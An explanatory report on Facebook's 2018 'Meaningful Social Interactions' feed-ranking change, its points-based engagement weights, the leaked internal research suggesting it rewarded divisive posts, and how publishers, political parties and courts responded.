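# Facebook's 2018 "Meaningful Social Interactions" change and the evidence that it rewarded outrage

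## What Facebook changed in January 2018 and how it scored posts

Facebook's News Feed, now called Feed, is the scroll of posts that people see when they open the site or the app. Software orders the posts separately for each person. On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that it would change this order to favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), meaning exchanges between people, especially friends and relatives. Software cannot sort posts by how meaningful they are, so the company used a points score: one point for a like and thirty for a comment of about five words or more. Outsiders learned of the points in September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on internal documents, which included warnings by Facebook's own researchers that the score rewarded divisive posts. The case has since become an example of a proxy objective in AI alignment, the field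 that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers want.

### How a ranked feed works

The people and pages that a user follows produce more posts than the user will read, so the platform has to choose which to show first. Eckles (2021) described the usual method in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The platform gathers the posts that a user could see. For each post, statistical models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely the user is to take actions such as liking it, commenting on it or hiding it. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight (a negative weight for hiding a post or unfollowing its author), adds up the results, and puts the post with the highest total at the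 top. A few extra rules stop one prolific friend's posts from filling the screen. *News Feed today*, Facebook's guide for news publishers, describes the same procedure in simpler terms and calls the total a "relevance score".

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the standard explanation for scoring posts by likes and comments. A company wants its users to be happy, to come back and to see advertisements, but nobody can measure how showing one post at one moment affects any of that. So the company uses engagement, meaning what users visibly do with a post, as a substitute that it can measure for every post almost at once.

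The models that make the predictions are enormous, and engineers have little direct control over what the models learn. But people choose the weights applied to the predictions, and Facebook chose a new set in late 2017.

### The announcement, and two reasons for it

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change in a post on his own page. According to the Reuters report that ran as Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* (2018), he said he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. He also said he expected the time people spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but thought the change would be good for the business in the long run.

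Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, explained the ranking change the same day in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018). Facebook already used reactions, comments and shares to rank posts. It would now also predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends, and show those higher. His examples were a friend seeking advice, a friend asking for travel tips, and a news article or video "prompting lots of discussion". Posts from friends and family would rank above public content, and pages whose posts drew little response would lose the most reach. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Otherwise, Mosseri treated a busy comment thread as a good sign and did not suggest that it might be busy because people were fighting.

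Axios' *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018) said Facebook was switching its measure of success from time spent to engagement, such as comments. According to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg says he wants Facebook to be more than just fun* (2018), Zuckerberg said at the next earnings report that Facebook had already cut the time people spent on it by 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes per daily user.

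Facebook's public reason for the change was users' well-being, and it had made the case a month earlier in *Hard Questions*, a post by two of its researchers. Ginsberg and Burke (2017) reviewed studies of how social media affects mood and concluded that the effect depends on how people use it. In one experiment, students told to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who had posted or talked to friends there. A study that Facebook ran with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University linked sending and receiving more messages, comments and posts to less loneliness and depression. The post therefore distinguished active use, which seemed to help, from passive use, which seemed to hurt. Later research gives this distinction weak support at best. Godard, in *A meta-analysis and intensive longitudinal investigation* (2025), pooled 141 studies and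 found mostly negligible links between either kind of use and well-being, although daily surveys of 495 young adults did tie active use to feeling connected, and feeling connected to better mood. Qiao and Ji (2026), in *The Differential Effects of Public and Private Active Social Media Use*, found that posting publicly had a stronger effect on Chinese adolescents' well-being than private messaging did, which doesn't fit well with the 2017 emphasis on one-to-one contact.

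Even taken at face value, the 2017 research supported a narrower score than the one Facebook adopted. Ginsberg and Burke stressed that the benefits came from one-to-one exchanges and were larger between close friends. They also cited a survey in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health. Facebook's score still added points for every like, and for comments between people who had never met.

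Facebook also had a second reason for the change, which it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares (users passing on someone else's post) had all declined through 2017, Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), the Journal article that first told the story of MSI from internal memos. Original posts, such as a paragraph or photo shared with friends, had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped it. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect the large volume of video and other professional material.

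Facebook's concern for well-being may have been sincere. In an internal training video, an employee said the company had an ethical duty not to turn its users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. On that view, Facebook didn't have to choose between well-being and usage, because whatever was good for users would eventually be good for its usage figures. But of the two, only usage was easy to measure. In an undated plan for a later ranking experiment, Facebook staff listed MSI among their "core growth metrics", alongside the number of sessions.

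### The points

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (CNN, 2021) gives the best account of the scoring values at launch, based on an internal note of 21 December 2017. Hagey and Horwitz had published nearly the same list a month before Metz's article.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction (love, haha, wow, sad, angry) | 5 |
| Reshare with no text added | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 5, 15 or 30 (accounts differ) |
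| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

News reports differ slightly on how Facebook scored responses to events. The Journal reported that a reply to an invitation earned 5 points and an RSVP 30, while CNN reported 15 for an RSVP. The reporters may have been reading different versions of the scale. The difference matters little for the argument over outrage, because RSVPs rarely start quarrels. The reports agree on reactions, and The Washington Post also reported that each counted for five likes, as Nieman Lab (2021) noted. An angry face initially earned as much as a heart, but Facebook later cut its value to zero.

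According to Metz, a comment counted as "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "I am so proud of you" and "You people make me feel sick" would both qualify. A message or reshare qualified if it included a photo or video.

Facebook then adjusted the points for the relationship between the two people involved. It multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Narayanan reads this adjustment as a deliberate limit on optimizing for engagement. A system designed only to maximize engagement would learn whether a user responds more to friends or to celebrities, and would not need preset multipliers. In his reading, Facebook added them because it wanted friends and family in the feed even where they drew fewer clicks.

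The News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017, and according to the December note, analysts had "a little over one month" to find rigorous weights. They relied partly on a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who responded than about the form of the response, which helped Facebook tune the multipliers. Facebook gave a plain reshare five times the weight of a like, even though many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

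The point scale also drew on experiments in which Facebook gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. Analysts used the results to estimate how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback, and those estimates fed into the scale. The points were therefore partly a measure of how well a response got people to post again, and Facebook was short of such posts. That was reasonable for a company to measure, but it differs from what most people would understand by "meaningful", since a person who receives a dozen furious replies may well come back to answer them.

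Metz also asked outside researchers about the method. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society thought it quite limited, since the note mentions no questions about the content of the posts and comments. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst said that a change this large called for "thousands of different ways of testing it". Facebook's spokeswoman replied that the company had run three tests on a subset of users before launch, with the new scale at various strengths. She denied that MSI was a "sea change", saying that likes, comments and shares had counted before.

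### From points to ranking

Strictly, the published points belong to a metric, a tally of interactions that have already happened, which the company used to judge its own success. Ranking has to work in advance, on predictions. Narayanan, who pieced the formula together from the leak and from Facebook's public statements, thinks that the same points served as the ranking weights. In simplified form:

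$$\text{score}(u,p) = a(u,p) \times \sum_k w_k \, P_k(u,p)$$

Here $P_k(u,p)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ will respond to post $p$ in way $k$ (such as a like or a significant comment), $w_k$ is the number of points for that response, and $a(u,p)$ is the adjustment for how close the user is to the poster. With these weights, a one-in-thirty chance of a significant comment adds as much to a post's score as a guaranteed like.

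According to Eckles, companies commonly link the metric to the ranking less directly. Engineers test different ranking weights on randomly chosen groups of users and keep the weights that raise the metric, within some limit on lost revenue. He gives "meaningful social interaction" as an example of such a metric and calls the attempt to measure it ambitious. If Facebook worked this way, the weights in its ranking software might not have matched the leaked list exactly. Either way, the ranking would tend to promote posts that people answer at some length.

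An invented example shows how strong that pressure could be, assuming that interactions between friends count at full value. A friend's holiday photo gets 40 likes and 2 significant comments, all from friends, and scores 40 + 60 = 100. A second post starts a quarrel among friends and gets 10 likes, 8 angry reactions and 12 significant comments, for a score of 10 + 40 + 360 = 410. The second post scores about four times as much as the photo, despite getting fewer responses (30 against 42) and far fewer friendly ones. If everyone in the quarrel were a stranger to everyone else, the 0.3 multiplier would reduce its score to 123, still above the photo's. The photo would score higher only if the multiplier for strangers were below about 0.24.

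Nearly all of the quarrel's points come from its comments, and the score ignores what a comment says. Twelve insults earn the same 360 points as twelve condolences of the same length. Facebook had separate systems that demoted clickbait and false news, and it could demote posts that broke its rules, but these measures would often not apply to a bitter argument over a truthful post about politics. The scoring formula alone doesn't show whether real feeds filled up with such arguments.

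### How the score became public

Most of this is public only because Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, took a large collection of internal documents when she left. The Journal based its series, the Facebook Files, largely on them, and the article by Hagey and Horwitz, published on 15 September 2021, was the third instalment. *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021) reported on 5 October, the day Haugen was to appear before the Senate, that she had also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. According to Gizmodo, her lawyers alleged in the complaints that Zuckerberg had misled investors in 2018 by presenting MSI as a move away from engagement.

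Haugen's lawyers gave Congress redacted copies of the documents, which a consortium of 17 news organisations, including CNN, then obtained. The Journal had already used some of the same documents, as Platformer's *The tier list* (2021) pointed out. So when the Journal and CNN report the same weight, that is good evidence that their reporters read the document correctly, but it is not a second, independent source for the number.

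Readers can now check a fair part of the record. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Gizmodo's directory of the leak by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, describes a cache of more than 1,300 documents, which Gizmodo released in batches from April 2022 to June 2023 after a committee of outside experts had reviewed and redacted them. The May 2022 batch covered ranking and included a series of notes revisiting the MSI metric, but the editors withheld parts one and three as sensitive, according to *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022). Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab, which had anonymously received a copy of material from the leak, opened a searchable collection on 18 October 2023. GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive* reports that the collection holds more than 800 documents in some 20,000 images and is free to anyone who registers.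 It includes a glossary of internal terms such as the "audience problem", the staff's name for the long decline in posting.

A leak of this kind can establish what the formula was at a given date, what staff told one another, and when a warning reached a manager. It is much weaker evidence of how typical any of it was. Haugen worked on civic integrity, where staff look for harm, and she chose which documents to take. Outsiders cannot count the memos with more favorable conclusions that she left behind. An employee's post on an internal forum is also not a company finding. For example, colleagues disagreed in the comments under a 2018 presentation about whether ranking was good at all. When a memo describes a test, outsiders mostly get the author's summary without the data, so they cannot redo the analysis. Narayanan also found few documents on the formula from after the first half of 2020,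 and he could not tell whether Facebook had made major changes to the weights since.

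## Facebook's own tests and memos, and what its managers did

The leaked documents record randomised tests of ranking changes, surveys of users, and analyses of patterns in posts that were already circulating. A randomised test can show that a ranking change altered what people did. A survey can show whether people liked the result, while a pattern among posts shows only that two things tend to occur together. The best-known warnings about outrage came from the weaker kinds of research, but Facebook did test some of the remedies its staff proposed.

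### What the product tests measured

MSI did well by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz reported that in tests from August 2018, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Metz described a research note of 6 November 2019 that looked back on 2018 and called MSI "beneficial for most metrics", including likes and comments between users, daily users and revenue.

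The two accounts differ on whether time spent rose or fell. The Journal reported that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the note that Metz read lists time spent looking at News Feed among the things that rose. Both may be right. People could have spent longer in the feed and less time on the rest of Facebook, or the two documents may have used different comparison groups. But News Feed takes up most of the time people spend on Facebook, so the first explanation would need a sizeable fall elsewhere. If time in the feed did rise, the change was less of a sacrifice than Zuckerberg had suggested.

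The gains were also uneven and fairly short-lived. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was "hurting" the number of daily Android users in India. According to the 2019 note, the company could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video, which the new ranking was supposed to displace. By the end of September 2018 Facebook had chosen 11 countries for a mix of MSI and video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" (visits to the site or app), and that better ranking of public content would do more.

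None of these measures distinguishes a kind comment from a cruel one, so a feed full of quarrels could have passed the same tests. Testing on a sample of users can also miss part of the effect, because publishers and politicians write for the whole audience. If they post angrier material because it spreads further under the new score, users who still have the old ranking will see angrier material too, and comparing the two groups won't show that increase.

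### What users told Facebook

In the summer of 2018 Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, and many said that the quality of their feeds had declined. According to one memo that Hagey and Horwitz read, however, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. That supports the design's extra credit for closeness, but the Journal's reporters concluded from the documents that the emphasis on reshares and comments outweighed this benefit.

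A fall in satisfaction during 2018 doesn't by itself show that MSI was to blame, because the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal broke that March and could have lowered satisfaction whatever Facebook's ranking did. To separate the two effects, Facebook would have to ask the same questions of a holdout, a group of users kept on an earlier version. It did survey a ranking holdout from 2018, according to the document list that Cameron and colleagues published, but the Journal doesn't report whether the summer surveys included such a comparison.

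Later complaints were harsher. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a confidential report from January 2020. The report warned that many users had come to associate Facebook with "feelings of exhaustion, discouragement, stress, and anger", and that many blamed it for strained relationships and lost friends. This is a poor result for a ranking system meant to strengthen friendships, although people would probably have fallen out over politics in an American election year under any ranking.

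### "Does Facebook reward outrage?"

An internal memo with that title, from November 2018, examined Facebook posts linking to BuzzFeed, whose chief executive had complained about the new ranking that autumn. It found that posts with more negative comments also got more clicks on the link. The memo then covered 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed, according to Metz.

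This correlation may have other explanations. A post that reaches more people will get more clicks and more comments of every kind, and news of a crime or scandal attracts both anger and readers wherever it appears. Clicks also earned no points on the leaked MSI scale, and Metz's account mentions no comparison with the period before January 2018. The memo is therefore weak evidence that MSI made Facebook angrier, but it is better evidence about incentives, because a publisher that relies on clicks would gain from making its commenters furious, and under MSI each of their comments could earn 30 points and help the post reach more people. The memo's author compared the result to feeding users fast food and wrote that the financial incentives did not appear to be "aligned with our mission".

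Researchers found a similar pattern in reshares, writing in memos quoted by Hagey and Horwitz that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". This is also a correlation, since people may share shocking material however a company ranks it. But Facebook then changed the ranking of reshares and measured what happened, as it eventually did with the angry reaction.

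### The angry reaction

Facebook counted each of the five reactions as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji takes more effort than a like and signals a stronger feeling. Before the 2018 launch, an employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. "It's possible," a colleague replied. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article that traced the weights over time, reports the exchange. It shows that someone saw the risk, but not that anyone with authority considered it. A former integrity employee told Platformer, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that much of the "internal debate" in the leaked documents came from people who had no part in the decisions. Lawyers redacted most names, so outsiders often can't tell which posts came from the people in charge.

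Better evidence came in 2019, when Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, toxic political posts, and misinformation about politics and health. The reaction was also ambiguous, because users could be angry at a post or at the event it reported. Zuckerberg had once publicly suggested using it to show dislike, but the software treated it as a reason to show users more posts of the same kind.

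Staff spent more than a year trying to change the weight given to reactions. In April 2019 Facebook began demoting posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, though it is unclear from the documents where the demotion applied or what effect it had. By July staff were circulating a proposal to count several reactions as one like or as nothing. A later proposal, near the end of the year, would have kept "love" and "sad" at four likes because they appeared on safer posts. Managers rejected the worldwide version at the last minute. "The voice of caution won out", an employee later wrote, meaning that the company preferred not to judge some emotions better than others. One employee raised a serious argument for that position, which was that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

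In 2020 further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, even from friends. Facebook first cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes, and then in the autumn cut the weight of anger to zero. According to a July 2020 proposal that Metz quotes, staff had also consulted the communications department about whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

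| Period | Angry | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, early 2018 | 5 | 5 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From autumn 2020 | 0 | love 2; accounts of the rest differ |

Sources disagree about the last row, though all give anger zero points. Merrill and Oremus give "love" and "sad" two points each. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* adds that "haha" and "wow" stayed at one and a half. Other press coverage of the internal announcement puts "haha", "wow" and "sad" at one.

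After the change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall. Merrill and Oremus take this to mean that there had been no trade-off after all. The finding is the most direct evidence in the leak that a weight in the score was spreading bad material. But Merrill and Oremus don't report how large the reductions were, and Facebook made other adjustments at about the same time. It raised the relative value of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to game the feed because each counted as much as 15 likes. Those adjustments may account for some of the improvement.

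Techdirt objected that the Post's headline, which gave five points for anger and one for a like, would lead readers to think that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion. That complaint about the headline is fair, because a heart also earned five points and nothing in the documents suggests that anyone wanted users to be angry. (Techdirt's own rewrite says that the 2018 cut applied only to anger. This seems to be a misreading, since Metz reports that all the reactions still had equal weights in December 2019.) But angry faces clustered on worse posts than hearts did, so weighting them equally had different effects. Facebook had evidence of this in 2019 and kept the weights equal until the following autumn.

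Angry reactions were also rare. A 2020 document lists weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry ones. At the launch weights, these would be worth 63 billion, 55 billion and about 2.1 billion points, so angry reactions would supply less than 2% of the points from these three responses. Their share would be even smaller if comments and the other reactions were included. The angry reaction alone would therefore make a weak case against MSI.

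These totals don't show what happened to particular posts, though. At the launch weights, a post with 100 likes and 300 angry reactions would score 1,600 points, 1,500 of them from anger. If angry reactions carried no weight, it would score 100. Most posts get few angry reactions and would keep nearly all their points, which may be why overall activity didn't fall. For the same reason, the result is a poor guide to what would happen if Facebook cut the weight of comments. In the invented quarrel from the previous section, removing the 40 points for angry reactions still leaves 370, compared with 100 for the holiday photo.

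### Reshares, and what Zuckerberg refused

Integrity staff, whose job was to limit false and abusive content, usually dealt with a harmful post by demoting it, for example by cutting its score in half. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. Merrill and Oremus write that the average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion. A post with a billion points could lose half of them and still appear at the top of a feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee said. Facebook also had to identify a harmful post before it could demote it. Both problems were reasons to change how the score treated reshares for all posts.

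In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", those that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. He wrote that such posts could go viral before Facebook could catch them. Staff later focused on a part of the score called downstream MSI, which added points to a post for the comments and reshares the software predicted it would get if the user passed it on. A false rumour could therefore rise in a user's feed partly because the user's friends were likely to argue about it.

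Early tests showed that reducing this component for civic content (Facebook's term for posts about politics and public affairs) and health content reduced the spread of falsehoods. Facebook made the change for both categories in the spring of 2020. But the change relied on software to identify civic posts, and in many countries at high risk of violence the software missed many of them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal announcement, therefore set out a plan to remove downstream share MSI from all content in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. A month-long test would compare this with two other measures, slowing posts that moved quickly down a chain of reshares and demoting posts at least two reshares deep. The three measures would be tested on a total of 3% of users, with another 1% as a control group. A colleague asked whether the evidence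 linking reshare depth to inflammatory content came only from the United States. The reply cited analysis from India and Indonesia, and said that demoting deep reshares had already worked in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took several proposals to Zuckerberg and described the meeting in an April 2020 memo. One proposal would have extended the downstream change beyond civic and health posts and beyond the few countries already covered. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote. He was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

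Zuckerberg refused to extend the change beyond politics and health if doing so would lower MSI much, but he did not stop the change for those two topics or forbid research into a wider one. This is Stepanov's account rather than a transcript, but she wrote it for colleagues who had to act on it and had little reason to invent a refusal. The condition was demanding because MSI counted comments and reshares, so a change designed to stop rewarding long chains of them would probably lower MSI even if nobody missed the posts it removed. Although the ranking team had concluded a year earlier that pursuing MSI no longer increased visits, managers could still have feared losing visits if MSI fell.

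One researcher tried turning off autoplay for videos in News Feed to encourage people to write their own posts. According to Cameron and colleagues' summary of the researcher's note, the researcher thought this might be good for users' well-being but hard to adopt widely, because it immediately reduced MSI and made sessions shorter. They also found that managers worried about more than engagement. According to a post from August 2019, Facebook dropped an update meant to favour high-quality news partly to avoid accusations of bias against conservatives. Fear of such accusations gave Facebook a reason to leave the score alone even where a fix would not have reduced engagement.

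### The retreat from politics, and the return

Facebook eventually adopted something close to the broader fix for political posts. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Integrity staff had been arguing roughly the same thing, though Facebook was also responding to user surveys and to criticism over the Capitol riot of January 2021.

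By then the company was trying to show people less politics, and that policy had large effects. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers more than five million posts by 40 American news organisations, along with posts by 21 non-news pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues. Reactions to news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the publishers kept posting at a steady rate, and reactions to the non-news pages rose. The steepest falls came close to when Meta, Facebook's parent company, extended the policy. Low-quality outlets lost the most, but high-quality ones also lost a great deal.

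On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop holding back political content. Average reactions per news post nearly doubled, from about 630 to 1,190, and the increase went to low- and medium-quality outlets. Talaga and colleagues can't separate the effect of the new policy from that of the start of Donald Trump's second term, and reactions are only an indirect measure of how many people saw a post. Still, the 78% fall is much larger than the change they find around the launch of MSI in 2018, which suggests how far Facebook could change the amount of political content in the feed when it chose to. It did so mainly by showing less political content of every kind, including good reporting, so the data can't be used to tell what a better score for comments would have achieved.

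Much of the 2018 approach survives in Meta's current description of how Feed ranks posts from friends, groups and followed pages. The software still predicts whether a user will comment, share or "meaningfully interact". One of the predictions it uses most is how many more comments a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it, which closely resembles downstream MSI. Meta now uses more than 100 prediction models, including some trained on surveys that ask whether a post was worth the user's time. It doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the surveys matter relative to the comments. But a predicted angry reaction, which once counted as much as five likes, now reduces a post's reach.

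### In court

Legal claims based on MSI have had little success. In an investors' lawsuit over the Haugen disclosures, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed the claim over Zuckerberg's description of the 2018 change because the investors had not shown that the description was false or that he disbelieved it. The order also dismissed the claims about the algorithm, partly because memos from 2017 to 2019 could not show that statements made in 2021 were false at the time. Other claims survived, and BLB&G's *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, an undated page by the investors' lawyers, says the case is in discovery. In a separate case, a judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy and content moderation, according to AP's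 *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

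## How publishers and political parties responded, and what outside data show

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that publishers' most divisive material was going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed post headed "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz read, and many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach a wide audience. Peretti blamed MSI and said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". By bad content he meant racial provocation, junk science, gross images and very disturbing news.

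The complaint fits the formula, which gave 30 points for a significant comment. The comments on that post would have outscored plain shares even if only one in seven was long enough to count. But BuzzFeed had built its business on content that spread on social media, so it had a commercial reason to object to any change that cut its reach. Peretti was also generalising from BuzzFeed's numbers and what he had noticed about other publishers' posts. That November, Facebook's staff examined the claim in the memo "Does Facebook reward outrage?" They found a correlation but couldn't trace it to MSI.

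### What the parties said

Politicians told Facebook much the same. A team of its researchers travelled around the European Union to talk to political parties, and described what they heard in an internal report dated 1 April 2019. Several parties said the 2018 change had altered politics "for the worse". In the passages that Metz quotes, the parties say that engagement with their positive posts and policy posts had fallen dramatically, so they now published far more negative material. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers also heard similar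 complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

Loveday Morris of The Washington Post asked Polish parties about Facebook's ranking in October 2021, in an article that Stars and Stripes reprinted. The head of social media for the far-right Confederation party called it a "hate algorithm" but was fairly content with it, since his party was good at emotional messages. His counterpart at the left-wing Razem party, which had not met Facebook's team, said that a post quoting an opponent's stupid remark reached lots of people, while her attempts to spread other posts through groups and short videos had done little. Their agreement is stronger evidence than another complaint from a mainstream party would be, because the two parties have almost nothing in common and only one was complaining. However, Confederation was formed only in late 2018, so it had no experience as a party with the old ranking.

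People who run a party's page can reliably say what they posted and why, but are much less reliable about what the ranking did. They can see that an attack got more shares than a policy post, but not how the attack would have done under the 2017 ranking. Parties also have an incentive to blame Facebook for their attacks rather than admit that they chose to make them. Polish and Spanish politics had both become more bitter for other reasons. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm that Hagey and Horwitz cite, found that the percentage of insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which could easily account for the rise.

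The interviews are still decent evidence that party staff in several countries believed by early 2019 that attacks spread further. Staff who believe this will write more attacks, and debate will get nastier, whether or not they have understood the software correctly.

### Publishers' lost traffic

Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from Comscore, which measures online audiences. From the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart, and 53% at Topix, a site known for its local forums. More than a dozen publishing executives told the reporters that the change exhausted their patience after years of shifting policies.

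The Comscore figures count all visits to each site, not just those from Facebook, and include no comparison group of sites that didn't depend on Facebook. Topix's former chief executive did say, though, that Facebook was its major source of traffic. The figures also fit somewhat poorly with the claim that the change rewarded outrage, since a hard-right site like Breitbart ought to have been good at starting arguments. The simplest explanation is that the new ranking cut the reach of publishers' pages in general, as Facebook had said it would, and that any advantage angry material had was often too small to make up for this.

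Referrals, meaning visits that begin with a click on Facebook, are a better measure, but few publishers disclose them. *The Great Facebook Crash*, a June 2018 Slate article by Will Oremus, gives Slate's figures. Slate got 28.33 million referrals from Facebook in January 2017 and 3.63 million in May 2018, a drop of 87%. Oremus wrote that referrals fell by more than 55% in 2018 alone, which implies a little over 8 million at the start of that year. So about four-fifths of the loss came before Facebook announced MSI. Some of that early loss was probably due to readers tiring of the news after the first weeks of Donald Trump's presidency, and Facebook had also been favouring friends and family over publishers since June 2016.

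Facebook offered Slate a different explanation for its drop in Facebook traffic in early 2018. Facebook had banned pages from taking money to share other people's content, and Slate had been paying a company to spread its stories through celebrities' pages, including George Takei's. That may explain part of Slate's drop. But Josh Marshall's site, Talking Points Memo, had never bought traffic and also lost Facebook referrals, according to his *How Facebook Punked and then Gut Punched the News Biz* (2018). In 2015 Facebook sent the site about five times as many visits as Twitter did. By mid-2018 it was sending fewer than half as many.

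European publishers fared very differently. Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change* (2018) examined 12 newspapers and broadcasters in six countries. Daily likes, shares and comments on their pages averaged 9.4% less in the 12 weeks after the announcement than in the 12 weeks before, but individual results ranged from a 32.5% fall to a 13.6% rise. Editors at Süddeutsche Zeitung and Le Monde said the decline had started in 2017. Four outlets kept posting at the same rate (the Finnish tabloid Iltalehti did so deliberately, to isolate the effect of the new ranking), and their results still ranged from a 28% fall to a 14% rise. Peretti's staff felt pushed towards worse content, but n-tv, LCI and Le Monde responded by posting less. LCI, a French broadcaster, said it had lost 30% of its traffic from Facebook and was rethinking what to post there.

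### What spread in the first year

When Facebook announced the change, Nieman Lab predicted that hyperpartisan pages would lose reach but that "their methods are getting a boost", because news would now have to provoke a response. The first data came from NewsWhip, which tracks public engagement with news. By March 2018 comments made up 11% of the engagement on top Facebook posts, up from 3.36% in January 2016, according to Nieman Lab's *Two months post News Feed tweak real news is not drowning* (2018). A score weighted towards comments should produce such a rise. Nieman Lab's *Has Facebook's algorithm change hurt hyperpartisan sites?* (2018) reported that popular hyperpartisan publishers were doing well, but so were many ordinary ones. NewsWhip found that few news publishers had an obvious drop in engagement, according to MediaPost's *Most Hard News Publishers Not Affected By Facebook Algorithm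 Changes*.

That can be consistent with the traffic figures, because people can comment on a story without opening it. Two social media professionals told Oremus that the same amount of engagement was now bringing in fewer visits.

A year after the change, Nicholson (2019) reported in NewsWhip's *The state of Facebook publishing in 2019* that engagement with web articles had dropped significantly in 2018 and then recovered sharply. In the first ten weeks of 2019, engagement was at least 50% higher than in the same weeks of 2018, on roughly the same number of posts. Thirty-six of the top hundred stories were about politics. "Angry" was the most common reaction to political stories, and Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher, according to Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019). The most-shared story of the year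 so far was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be near Waco, Texas. Its headline gave the location only as "in our area", so people all over the country presumably took it for local news.

Both accounts describe Facebook in early 2019, but they are weak evidence about the cause because neither gives the same breakdown of topics and reactions for 2017. Nieman Lab also conceded that this material might have risen without the ranking change.

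### Checking the parties' account

Sotrender, a Polish analytics firm, analysed posts on the official pages of Poland's major parties for The Washington Post. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get many shares, whereas previously a mix of positive and negative posts had done well. This supports what the parties told Facebook about incentives.

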